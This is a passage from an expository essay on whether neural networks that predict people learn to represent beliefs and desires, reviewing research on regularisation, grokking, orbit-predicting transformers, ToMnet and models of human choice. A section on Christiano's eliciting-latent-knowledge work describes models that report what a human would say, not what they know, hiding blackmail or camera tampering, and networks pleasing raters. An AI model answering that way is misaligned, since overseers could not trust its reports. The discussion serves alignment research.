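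Their account of how beliefs change shows how closely the two are connected. Suppose a man is 90 per cent sure that he has locked his car. Pressing the button on his key again will matter only if he hasn't, so he presses it, just as he would if he were certain that the car was unlocked. In their framework, an agent that needs to succeed only once should always act as if it hasn't succeeded yet. We can therefore attribute to it beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, but those beliefs may have to include the assumption that it has failed so far, even if it has probably succeeded.

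In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, which contains the proofs, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) suggest that these results cast doubt on attempts to tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour, including the comparison of agents and devices. They are right that we can't tell them apart by asking whether some interpretation fits, because one always does. But Orseau and colleagues compare how well the two kinds of description predict behaviour, and the contrived interpretations predict it badly. To describe an environment in which any departure from what the system does is fatal, we have to list everything it does, so we might as well describe it as a device.

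McGregor and colleagues accept that they can't yet use their framework to tell which interpretations are better. They suspect the answer involves the limits on an agent's memory and computing power. They have started with the case of a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed a junction. He may do best by choosing at random at each junction, so the only optimal behaviour for an agent with no memory can involve chance.

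### What two predictors can translate

If so many interpretations fit, two machines could predict the woman equally well but explain her in different terms. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows how much of one machine's explanation we could recover from the other's. In the theorem, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent variable to explain the connection between the observations. If each observation alone determines Alice's variable, Wentworth and Lorell call it a natural latent, and she can compute it from Bob's. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, he can compute it from Alice's, so the two variables contain exactly the same information.

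People are too unpredictable for a single observation to determine exactly what they want, but the theorem also has an approximate version. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ each leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable on their own, and that Bob's variable fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

For example, suppose Alice's variable is whether a customer prefers tea or coffee, both are equally likely, and customers order their favourite nine times in ten. A single order leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the customer's preference. If X₁ and X₂ are single orders, the theorem guarantees only that at most 0.94 bits of uncertainty remain once we know Bob's variable. This is almost useless, because there was only one bit of uncertainty at the start. But if X₁ and X₂ are batches of 11 orders each,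 one batch leaves only about 0.0015 bits, and the limit falls to about 0.003 bits. Whatever Bob's variable is, it must then contain almost all the information about which drink the customer prefers.

Some data have no natural latent. If a customer's choice depends only on a mood that passes before the next order, there is no lasting preference to infer from the two batches. When a natural latent exists, it is the smallest variable that can explain the connection between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect that systems that must pass their predictions through a narrow channel will often use natural latents, though they haven't proved this. Their argument is a reason to think that pressure towards simplicity would lead a predictor to keep a record of people's lasting preferences.

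The theorem allows Bob to interpret the record differently from Alice. "She prefers tea" and "she dislikes tea and always picks what she dislikes" carry the same information, so Alice could compute her variable from either. The same applies to the man who seldom wears a seatbelt. In the simple model of him, his behaviour depends only on v − b, the value he places on protection minus the strength of his laziness. A year of drives lets Alice estimate that difference. If she assumes that everyone is equally lazy, she can also estimate v, and the theorem guarantees that she could compute it from Bob's variable too. But Bob might assume that everyone values protection equally, and take the same number to measure the man's laziness.

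## Does regularisation lead a network to the description people would choose?

The penalties that engineers use in practice are easier to compute than the length of the shortest program, and each favours something different.

### What the usual regularisers penalise

The commonest explicit regulariser is the L2 penalty. It adds up the squares of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects the next. If E(w) is the error on the training data, training looks for the weights that minimise

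E(w) + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training, has almost the same effect. In both cases, a weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough.

Keeping weights small doesn't always lead a network to the description a person would choose. Suppose the kitchen network has two inputs that always agree in the training data. One is 1 when Anna is in the room, and the other is 1 when her coat is on the hook. To work out whether she saw Ben move the milk, the network could give Anna's presence a weight of 1 and the coat a weight of 0, or it could give each a weight of 0.5. Its predictions on the training data would be the same, but the L2 penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 for the first choice and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for the second. L2 regularisation therefore favours giving the coat as much weight as Anna's presence. The predictions would differ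 only when the inputs disagreed, for example if Anna went out without her coat.

Small weights don't guarantee a short description. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, a thousand random weights between −0.01 and 0.01 add at most 0.1 to it, although writing them all down would take pages. "Multiply by 1,000" is a very short instruction, but a single weight of 1,000 adds a million to the penalty.

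Dropout switches off each neuron in a layer with some probability p at each step of training, and scales up the others to compensate. If a network used a single neuron to record where Anna thinks the milk is, it would lose that record half the time when p is 0.5. Dropout therefore favours networks that store information redundantly. The network can still have a variable for Anna's belief, since a variable can be spread over many neurons, but dropout makes it less likely that a single neuron will hold that variable.

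With early stopping, engineers test the network on held-back examples during training and stop when its score no longer improves. This adds no penalty, but it favours whatever the network learns quickly. The kitchen network would probably learn that people open the fridge in the morning long before it learned to keep track of who saw Ben move the milk.

Engineers can also make one internal layer narrow, so that everything the network has learned about a scene must pass through a few numbers before it makes a forecast. Wentworth and Lorell expect this kind of channel to favour natural latents. It limits how much information gets through, whatever the information is about. If the layer had room for only one number about Anna, the network might use it for where she thinks the milk is or for how often she opens the fridge, depending on which improved its forecasts more.

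### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out exactly what a small network had learned under weight decay. They trained the network, a transformer (the design behind most language models), to add two numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 comes to 37. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

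The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it still did badly on new ones. Over the next 8,000 passes it built up a general method alongside the memorised answers, with almost no change in its accuracy on new pairs, which then rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. The general method did the same job with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. Early stopping would probably have ended the training before the accuracy rose.

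A person would add the two numbers and take away 113 if the total was too large. The network used trigonometry. We can picture its method as five dials that turn at different speeds:

1. For each number, turn each dial by that many steps. On one of the dials, a step is 14/113 of a full circle.
2. Combine the turns for the two numbers, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum.
3. Give each possible answer c a score, which is the sum over the five dials of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
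4. Choose the answer with the highest score.

On the first dial, 100 steps and then 50 leave the pointer 66/113 of the way round, exactly where 37 steps would leave it. One dial isn't enough to identify 37, because some wrong answers leave the pointer in almost the same place. For example, 45 scores 0.998 on the first dial, where 37 scores 1. But if the five dials count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores only about 1.4.

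Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output and confirmed that it relied on this method. The network did worse than chance without the five dials, and its error fell by 70 per cent when only the dials were left.

The choice of regulariser mattered. Without one, the network never learned the general method. With dropout, it learned the method in all three runs at each of the rates tested, 0.2 and 0.5. It never did so with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the trigonometric method requires it to be spread out. The network's design matters too. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information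 between positions, can learn methods of addition that don't use the trigonometric formulas.

The strength of the penalty has to suit the amount of data. With the original weight decay, a network trained on a clock with 53 hours kept its memorised answers, and it learned the general method only when the researchers made the decay five times as strong. They think this is because there were far fewer answers to memorise, so memorising them incurred little penalty. Strength also affects how long a network takes to generalise. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicted that halving the weight decay would double this time, though its experiments departed from the prediction at very high and very low weight decay.

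These results support part of Steiner's hypothesis. A list of people's habits, like the table of memorised sums, grows with the number of people and settings it covers, while a method for predicting what someone will do from what they want and believe stays about the same size. With enough varied data, weight decay could make a network switch from the list to the method. But the penalty doesn't ensure that the method is one people would recognise. "Take away 113" is shorter in English than a description using cosines, but it presumably needs larger weights in this network. Similarly, a network might find a general method of predicting people that needs slightly fewer large weights than ours and doesn't represent their beliefs separately.

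### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Isaac Newton's law of gravity also explains the path, and it applies to things that don't orbit anything. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicted orbits had learned Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average.) They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. If it had already been using Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to do this well.

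It did badly. Even after the model had trained further on 10,000 solar systems, a program that searched for the formula best matching its answers found only formulas that made no physical sense. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and left out distance. Each of four other samples gave a different formula. When Vafa and colleagues gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

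The same paper tested networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, one network often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. It had kept enough information about the board to predict which moves could come next, but had lost some of the rest. A network trained to predict people could similarly lose the distinction between beliefs that lead to the same action. Suppose one woman opens the fridge because she wants milk and thinks there is some inside, while another opens it to get juice because she thinks the milk has run out. A network that had to predict only their next movement could treat them as the same.

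Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed for more specific reasons. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of their map into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label. The network started with no information about which bins were next to each other, and never fully learned it. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the bins' true positions from the network's representations, R² was only about 0.86, so the network couldn't measure distances accurately enough to use a law that depends on them.

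In their own experiments, they gave the network the positions as ordinary numbers. They also added random noise to the positions during training, which is another regulariser, so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. Finally, they varied how many past positions it could see. Newton's law needs only two, since for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (Δt)² × acceleration,

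and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now.

| Positions the network could see | Fit of probes for the force | Fit of probes for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network was given two positions, its activations encoded Newton's forces almost exactly, and when it was given a hundred, they encoded Kepler's ellipses. This evidence comes from probes, which show what information a network contains more clearly than how the network uses it. All the planets in these experiments also orbited the same sun, which makes the law easier to learn than in the original test.

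The network that was given a hundred positions also made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Engineers choosing by accuracy would therefore have picked the network without Newton's law. People have used both descriptions, and the researchers got the one they wanted by limiting the network's input.

This remedy would be hard to apply to people. A network with years of data about Anna might do what the hundred-position network did and extrapolate from her past behaviour. But if we gave it only the last few seconds of data, that data wouldn't show whether she was in the room an hour ago when Ben moved the milk. What Anna does next depends on her present state, just as a planet's next position depends on its present state. But two observations reveal the planet's state, while much of the evidence for Anna's is in the past.

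### Probabilities over hidden states

A network that predicts something it can't fully observe may have to keep track of several possibilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (September 2026), using hidden Markov models. These are simple random processes that move between hidden states and produce letters with probabilities that depend on the state.

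Suppose a process has two hidden states. In state A it prints F nine times in ten and otherwise Q, and in state B it does the reverse. After each letter, it has a one in ten chance of switching to the other state. If we start with no idea which state it is in and see an F, the probability that it was in state A rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability that it is in state A now is

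0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The chance that the next letter is F is therefore 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 76 per cent. An ideal predictor repeats this calculation after every letter.

Researchers call the resulting probabilities (here 0.82 and 0.18) the predictor's belief state. The phrase is misleading in a discussion of the intentional stance, because it refers to the predictor's uncertainty about the process that prints the letters, and that process doesn't believe anything.

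Balcells and colleagues gave sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes to six openly available language models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4. They invented 30 of the processes for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The models received no description of the processes and no further training. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, probes on the models' activations could recover the correct probabilities over each process's hidden states. The best R² was between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of process and model. The probes failed when the researchers shuffled the probabilities so that they no longer matched the letters.

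In the two-state example, a probe couldn't distinguish the belief state from the forecast of the next letter, since we can calculate either from the other. Many of the 40 processes don't have this problem, because two belief states can give the same forecast for the next letter but different forecasts for later ones. For most of these processes, the activations contained more information about the hidden states than the next-letter forecast could explain.

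The researchers also changed the activations to encode a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those the new state implied, whereas inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that the models use the part of their activations the probes identified. It is weaker evidence that they use the whole belief state, because changing it usually changes the next-letter forecast too, and that alone might account for the result. Balcells and colleagues had also selected processes that language models predict well.

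Andreas's equation for an ideal text predictor includes a term of this kind, for the state the writer might be in. The experiment shows that ordinary language models can compute something close to it for a simple source. If a person's actions depend on a few hidden facts about her, including what she wants and where she thinks the milk is, a good predictor might track the probabilities of those facts in the same way.

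But the researchers had built their processes and knew what the hidden states were, whereas nobody has a list of Anna's. A network could predict her by tracking probabilities over her moods, her routines or some combination that has no name, and it would still have a belief state in the technical sense. The network's uncertainty is also different from hers. It might be certain that the milk is on the table and 70 per cent confident that Anna thinks it is in the fridge, while Anna has no doubt about where it is. To find the intentional stance in a network, we would need a record of what Anna thinks that can differ from the network's own estimate of where the milk is.

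### A penalty for modelling people differently

Steiner never expected the L2 penalty and dropout to be enough to teach an AI human values. He took from them the more general idea that engineers can add a term to what training minimises to give a model some property other than accuracy. To favour the intentional stance, they might minimise

E(h) + λ · C(h) + μ · S(h),

where S(h) measures how far the model h departs from the way people model one another, and μ sets how much that matters.

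S is hard to write because human ideas about belief and desire are vague and full of exceptions. If nobody can write it by hand, engineers will have to train a second network to compute it, perhaps from examples of people judging whether a description of someone makes sense. But the second network would also be predicting people, since it predicts their judgements, and it might learn to do so in a way that departs from human reasoning in unfamiliar cases. To prevent this, engineers would need another penalty on the second network, and would face the same problem again. Steiner asked how to end this regress but didn't offer an answer.

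Parts of S may be easy enough to write by hand. In a simulated kitchen, engineers know when Anna was in the room, so they could penalise the network whenever a fixed part of it failed to record where she last saw the milk. This would require no human judgements and would start no regress. But it covers only one sort of belief, and there is no equally simple rule for what Anna wants. We can't just record what a person did, because a man who doesn't fasten his seat belt may have wanted to.

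### Biasing a planner towards rationality

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used a network with one part for an agent's rewards and another for its planner, and it had to learn both from the agent's behaviour. The planner-reward theorems show that this is impossible without some further assumption, so they built in a bias by hand, the assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want.

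The agents were simulated walkers on a grid of 14 by 14 squares, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others had human-like faults, such as seeing only nearby rewards, giving in to a small reward on the way to a large one, or underestimating the risk of slipping onto a bad square. Each type also had a version that sometimes chose worse moves at random. Shah and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate perfect walkers whose rewards they knew. They then trained the network to fit other walkers without being given their rewards, adjusting the planner and its estimate of the rewards together. Starting from a rational planner acts as a regulariser, because training tends to find a solution near where it starts.

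They evaluated the inferred rewards by working out the best plan for those rewards and checking how much of the maximum possible true reward it would earn. They also rearranged the walls and tested how well the network then predicted the walkers' moves.

| | Planner started as rational | Planner started at random |
|---|---|---|
| True reward earned, average for all walkers | 86.4% | 2.6% |
| Moves predicted, perfect walker | 63.6% | 72.4% |
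| Moves predicted, short-sighted walker | 56.1% | 62.8% |

The network that began with a random planner was the better predictor, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. It probably couldn't have predicted so many moves on rearranged maps without some record of which squares the walkers were heading for. That record may have been in a form that only its planner could use. If so, in Wentworth's terms, the network contained the walkers' goals, but people couldn't have pointed to them.

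This is one of the clearest signs that training for accuracy alone may not produce a description people would recognise, even when engineers provide separate places for the reward and the planner. The planner had an L2 penalty in both cases, so that penalty wasn't enough to produce one either. The bias towards rationality produced a recognisable description but made the network somewhat less accurate.

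The bias towards rationality helped partly because the walkers really were fairly rational. It could mislead the network about the man who seldom wears a seatbelt. His behaviour fits either laziness or a taste for risk, and the network would conclude that he enjoys the risk because the bias favours the explanation with the least laziness.

Shah and colleagues also compared the learned planner with an exact one that always planned perfectly. When the walker also planned perfectly, the exact planner led to 98.1 per cent of the possible reward and the learned one to about 88 per cent. When the walker sometimes made worse moves at random, the exact planner led to only 8.7 per cent and the learned one to 91.3 per cent. An exact assumption about how people think therefore works very well if it is correct but may fail completely if it is even slightly wrong. They concluded that AI systems would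 need something between an exact planner and a learned one, at least until learned planners improved. They tested only simulated walkers, whose faults are much simpler than those of real people.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, considers a closely related problem. He imagines training a model to watch video of the last few days and answer questions about what will happen next, using people's answers about what did happen. The model could learn to translate its own picture of the world into English, or it could learn to give the answer a person would give. Both methods produce the same answers as long as the people are right. But if someone is going to blackmail Alice and hide it well, a model that learned the second method will answer that nothing will happen to her, even if its own picture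 of the world includes the blackmail.

Christiano uses invented numbers to show why a simplicity prior might favour a model that gives the answer a person would give over an honest model, which translates its picture of the world directly into English. Suppose that picture takes a trillion bits to describe. Because it already includes people, the first model may need only 1,000 more bits to locate the answer a person would give. The honest model might need 10,000 more, because it has to specify what all the words mean. It is then 9,000 bits longer, so a simplicity prior would make it less likely by a factor of 2^9,000.

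He proposed a way for the translation to save as many bits as it takes to describe. The model would first learn both ways of answering, which takes 11,000 bits, without the details of how people behave. It would then fill in those details, requiring the two ways of answering to agree on the training data. If people use English correctly in only one in 2^10,000 of the possible descriptions of them, this requirement saves 10,000 bits. The total is then a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for the model that only predicts human answers.

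Even if this worked, it would only remove the honest answers' disadvantage. Christiano would still need a way to favour them, and he suggested adding examples where more careful investigation had shown that people's first answers were wrong. He called the assumptions behind this step "somewhat-heroic".

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano, examines whether an ordinary simplicity prior might be enough. It concludes that it may be, depending on how the model describes people. A model that can predict what people say must contain a lot of information about English, which the honest translation could reuse. But if the model describes people neuron by neuron, that information may be very hard to extract. If it describes how people reason, including their mistakes, it may be easiest to copy that reasoning without correcting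 the mistakes.

The paper also describes several ways that Christiano's proposal and variations on it could fail. In one variation, the two ways of answering have to agree only on questions that the person in the model could understand. The model can meet this condition with little complexity by describing a person who understands nothing. That description wouldn't fit the training data, but it removes the reduction in complexity that was supposed to offset the complexity of the honest translation.

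In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) restated the problem for a model that predicts what cameras will show, when someone may have tampered with them. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered rewards for solutions. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it said that for each training method it had thought of, it could describe a case in which the method would fail, though such cases might not arise in practice.

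Steiner's learned penalty could fail in the same way. If people rate how sensibly a network describes someone, the network may learn to produce descriptions the raters approve of while still predicting that person by other means.

But a model that answers as people would may still model people well. To predict that a guard will say "nobody came in" after watching doctored footage, it has to work out what he would conclude from the footage, even though the model itself represents the intruder. It could simulate his neurons, but it may be simpler to keep track of what he has seen and what he now believes. The pressure towards simplicity that makes such a model dishonest could therefore also lead it to represent people's false beliefs.

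## What models trained to predict behaviour have learned

Engineers can build a model that predicts people by assuming they act to get what they want, or they can let a network learn its own method. If the intentional stance is efficient, this assumption should help most when data are scarce, and a network with plenty of data might learn something like it without being given it. Researchers have tried both approaches on simulated drivers, artificial agents in mazes and real people choosing between gambles.

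### Merging in front of another driver

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), compared the two for a self-driving car. The car was in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead of it in the middle and right-hand lanes and another driver behind. Its best move was to merge into the left lane in front of this driver, who would then slow down to make room. To plan that, the car had to predict the driver's response.

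The "driver" was a program, and no people took part. The program looked five time steps ahead and chose the actions with the highest reward. It earned reward for making progress, keeping clear of other cars, staying in its lane and driving smoothly. It also had access to the car's plan, which a real driver wouldn't have.

One version of the car treated the driver as an agent maximising a reward. It already had the right list of things the driver cared about and the right account of how the driver planned, so it only had to learn how much each thing mattered. The other version used an ordinary neural network, which predicted the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and the car's own plan. Both versions started with recordings of the driver alone on the road.

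The car programmed to treat the driver as rational merged in front before it had any data on how the two cars interacted, and it improved as data was added. The car with the neural network let the driver pass and merged behind. More recordings didn't change this. Letting the car collect its own data didn't help either, because it never tried to cut in and so never recorded the driver making room. It caught up only when its training data included recordings of a car that already merged the best way, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the other car.

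At the start, the two models made almost the same predictions about the driver. Their predictions differed when the car did something new. The network's training data showed only a driver with nobody to react to, so it predicted that the driver would carry on regardless. The other model represented the driver as wanting to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would brake. Dennett's Martians had a similar gap in their knowledge of the stockbroker.

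The assumption was correct here, because the researchers had written the driver to match it. They then altered the driver in eight ways. One driver had blind spots, one looked only a single step ahead, one panicked and stopped when a car came up close behind, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the self-driving car. The car that assumed a rational driver still did better than the network at first. With enough data the network caught up in most cases, but it never did better.

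However, Swamy and colleagues scored how well the car drove, and better driving didn't always come from better predictions. The rational model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the car merged. This happened to work out well over the whole journey, but the car planned only a short way ahead, and an accurate prediction would have made merging look like a bad idea. In an earlier version of the experiment, the car came up behind a driver to get them to move over, and almost any prediction led to the right plan. The researchers expect that a network with suitable data would usually outperform a model with false assumptions.

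When both models were trained on the original driver and tested on the altered ones, the rational model generally transferred better. However, some of the altered drivers were slower, which made it easier to merge in front of them.

The assumption helped a great deal when there was little data and, as Westra would expect, in situations that were new to the car. The experiment doesn't show whether a network would learn to make the assumption on its own. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, a network predicted simulated walkers slightly better without a bias towards rationality.

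### A network that watched agents in mazes

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a network, ToMnet, that had to learn for itself how agents behave. (Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.) The agents were programs that moved around small grids containing walls and four coloured objects. After observing an agent in a few of these grids, ToMnet predicted what the agent would do in a new one.

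ToMnet had three parts. One summarised the agent's past behaviour as a short list of numbers, another summarised what the agent had done so far in the current maze, and the third used both summaries to make the prediction. The researchers chose this layout but didn't specify what the summaries should contain.

In one experiment, each agent strongly preferred one of the objects and took the best route to it. When the researchers limited ToMnet's summary of an agent's past behaviour to two numbers and plotted them, agents with different favourites fell in different regions of the plot, even when ToMnet had to predict only the next move. In another version, a fifth of the agents were heavily penalised for moving and usually took whatever was nearest. If an agent had previously gone out of its way for the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in the new maze.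 If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would probably do so again.

The next agents were neural networks, and they were either blind, sighted without a memory, or sighted with one. ToMnet now needed a summary of eight numbers, and the researchers could find hardly any structure in them. They then added a regulariser that penalised the summary for carrying information about the agent. In the earlier formula, C(h) was roughly the amount of that information, and λ rose from 0 to 0.01 during training. With the penalty, two of the eight numbers recorded which kind of agent it was, two recorded its favourite object, and the other four went unused. For blind agents, whose behaviour didn't reveal a favourite, the numbers for the favourite stayed at their default values.

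This is close to what Steiner hoped regularisation would do. The task hadn't changed, but the penalty led the network to store what an agent wanted separately from what it could see and remember. It probably worked so neatly because the researchers' agents, unlike people, differed in only a few ways, so the shortest useful summary of an agent was a list of those differences.

The summary also separated the sighted agents without a memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise. This is a habit, and attributing a desire to the agent wouldn't help to predict it. The penalty had favoured whatever information best distinguished the agents, whether or not it reflected what they wanted.

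### Passing a test of false belief

Psychologists often use a story to test whether children understand false beliefs. Sally leaves an object and doesn't see it being moved while she is away, and the child has to say where she will look for it. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave ToMnet a version of this task. Their agents could see only the five-by-five block of squares around them, and had to visit a star before going to their favourite object. One time in ten, the objects changed places when the agent reached the star. If the agent was close enough to see the change, it changed course. Otherwise, it headed for where it had last seen the object.

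ToMnet's input included the whole maze and every swap. It correctly predicted that a swap within an agent's sight would make the agent much less likely to turn back, and that a swap out of sight would have much less effect. However, it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. When trained on agents with different fields of view, it inferred from each agent's past behaviour how far that agent could see, and adjusted its predictions to match.

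"Machine Theory of Mind" describes as most surprising its finding that ToMnet showed the same pattern even when it had never seen a swap in training. The paper concludes that an understanding of false beliefs can arise just from watching competent agents that can't see everything.

A simpler explanation would be that the network had learned to give distant objects little weight, since an agent's next step may depend more on nearby ones. Moving distant objects would then barely change the network's forecast, whatever the agent believed. The results for agents with different fields of view suggest that ToMnet had learned more than this, but they could still come from a record of how far each agent sees, like the kitchen network's record of who was in the room.

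Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train ToMnet explicitly to predict what an agent believed. They first trained the agents to output where they believed each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those outputs. It learned to do so fairly well, but because it had learned from the answers, we can infer little about what it represented before this training. They acknowledge that nobody has such direct access to other people's beliefs in real life.

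### Later doubts about the network

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) describes ToMnet's success without criticism, but its experiments on other networks give grounds for caution. Four networks learned to answer questions about stories in which, for example, Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry after Sally has left. The best version of each answered every question correctly when the stories came one at a time. When several stories came in a row, their accuracy was between 82 and 94 per cent, below the researchers' 95 per cent threshold for success. Adding an occasional irrelevant sentence to the single stories reduced accuracy to between 88 and 96 per cent. The paper warns that doing well on toy tasks like these isn't enough to show that a model can reason. The networks also had trouble saying where the milk had been at the beginning, so their difficulty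 was with tracking more than one version of the world, not only with beliefs.

A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) attributes the success of a related network, ToMnet-N, on a false-belief task mainly to patterns in its training data, about a tenth of which involved false beliefs. This can't fully explain the original network's success, because it did just as well without any swaps in its training data. A tendency to ignore distant objects could explain both results.

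Another complaint is that ToMnet needed so much data. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* cites the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who pointed out that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Babies have brains that evolved among other people, so the comparison is better evidence of what ToMnet lacked at the start than of what it eventually learned. But it suggests that a network comes to treat others as having goals less readily than we do.

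Other researchers adapted ToMnet to three-dimensional animations. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), this version did worse in almost all conditions than a program with a built-in model of agents and their goals. The program also had a built-in model of physics and needed an accurate reconstruction of each scene, so it had advantages besides its assumptions about minds. *POPKI* compared the adapted network with people's ratings of how surprising an agent's behaviour was, in scenes that varied what the agent could see. The correlation was 0.38, which wasn't statistically significant. Correlations of that size often fail to reach significance with only a couple of dozen scenes, so the network may have captured a little of the pattern, but it didn't capture much.

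*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) tests more directly whether representing beliefs helps with predicting actions. It compares a network trained only to predict an agent's actions with one that also learned to predict the agent's beliefs. The largest gain came after 750 runs, when the network that also learned beliefs was right 69.5 per cent of the time and the other 67.6 per cent. With only 150 runs, neither was reliably better, and the gain was smaller after many more runs. Learning about beliefs seems to have helped most when the network had enough data to get the beliefs right but not enough to predict actions as well without them.

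### Choosing between gambles

The same thing happens with real people, at least when they choose between gambles. Most people would rather have nothing for certain than a 50 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 50 per cent chance of losing it, although the two are worth the same on average. In the standard theory of rational choice, a person picks the gamble with the highest value of

Σ p · u(x),

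where p is the probability of each outcome x and u(x) is how much the person values it. This is a small version of the intentional stance, with p for what the person believes and u for what they want. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, changes both parts to allow for human quirks:

Σ π(p) · v(x).

Here π distorts the probabilities, and v treats losses differently from gains. Suppose losing $100 matters twice as much as winning it, and π doesn't change the probabilities. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so people turn it down.

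Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues used a later theory called BEAST in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). BEAST starts from each gamble's average payoff and adds four biases, such as tendencies to expect the worst and to avoid regret. It resembles the complicated rule used by Brown, Dennett's second gambler, but still describes someone who wants money.

In a 2015 competition with 90 problems, entrants had to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. BEAST's mean squared error was 0.0099, while ordinary machine-learning methods given only the descriptions of the gambles had errors between 0.055 and 0.074. Bourgin and colleagues later trained a network to imitate BEAST's answers to about 100,000 invented problems, then trained it further on the real choices, which reduced the error to 0.0053. The training on BEAST's answers acted as a regulariser, like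 the rational starting planner in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

To see whether the advantage would last, they collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems. They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks with and without the first stage on different shares of the rest.

| Share of the training problems used | Reduction in error from starting with BEAST |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.023 |
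| 25% | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 0.00002 |

When trained on 1 per cent of the problems, or about a hundred, networks that had started with BEAST were wrong by roughly 13 percentage points about how many people would choose a gamble, and those that hadn't were wrong by roughly 20 (errors of 0.016 and 0.039). When trained on all the problems, both were wrong by about 10 points. Starting with BEAST still made training faster, but it no longer made the predictions noticeably better.

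Pushing a network to be simple still helped after the psychological theory had stopped helping. On the full data, a sparse network with fewer than 10,000 parameters had an error of 0.0091, while the best fully connected network, with about 100,000, had an error of 0.0103. We can't tell from its accuracy whether the sparse network learned a compact version of the theory from the choices or found some other compact description.

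With enough data, a network may predict people's choices better without a theory. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a study from the same year in which Joshua Peterson and colleagues compared two approaches. One kept the structure of classic theories but let a neural network find the best shape for functions such as the utility function u. The other used a network without that structure. On the full set of problems, the unstructured network predicted people's choices better than every existing psychological theory.

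This counts more against the theories in their present form than against beliefs and desires. An unstructured network can still calculate something like Σ p · u(x) and then correct it. But predicting these choices hardly required a separate record of what anyone believed. The participants usually read the odds on the screen, and nearly all of them presumably wanted more money, so a network could build both facts into a fixed rule for predicting responses to gambles.

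### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built Centaur, a single model meant to predict people's behaviour across much of experimental psychology. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added a small number of new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original total. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of the words that recorded people's choices.

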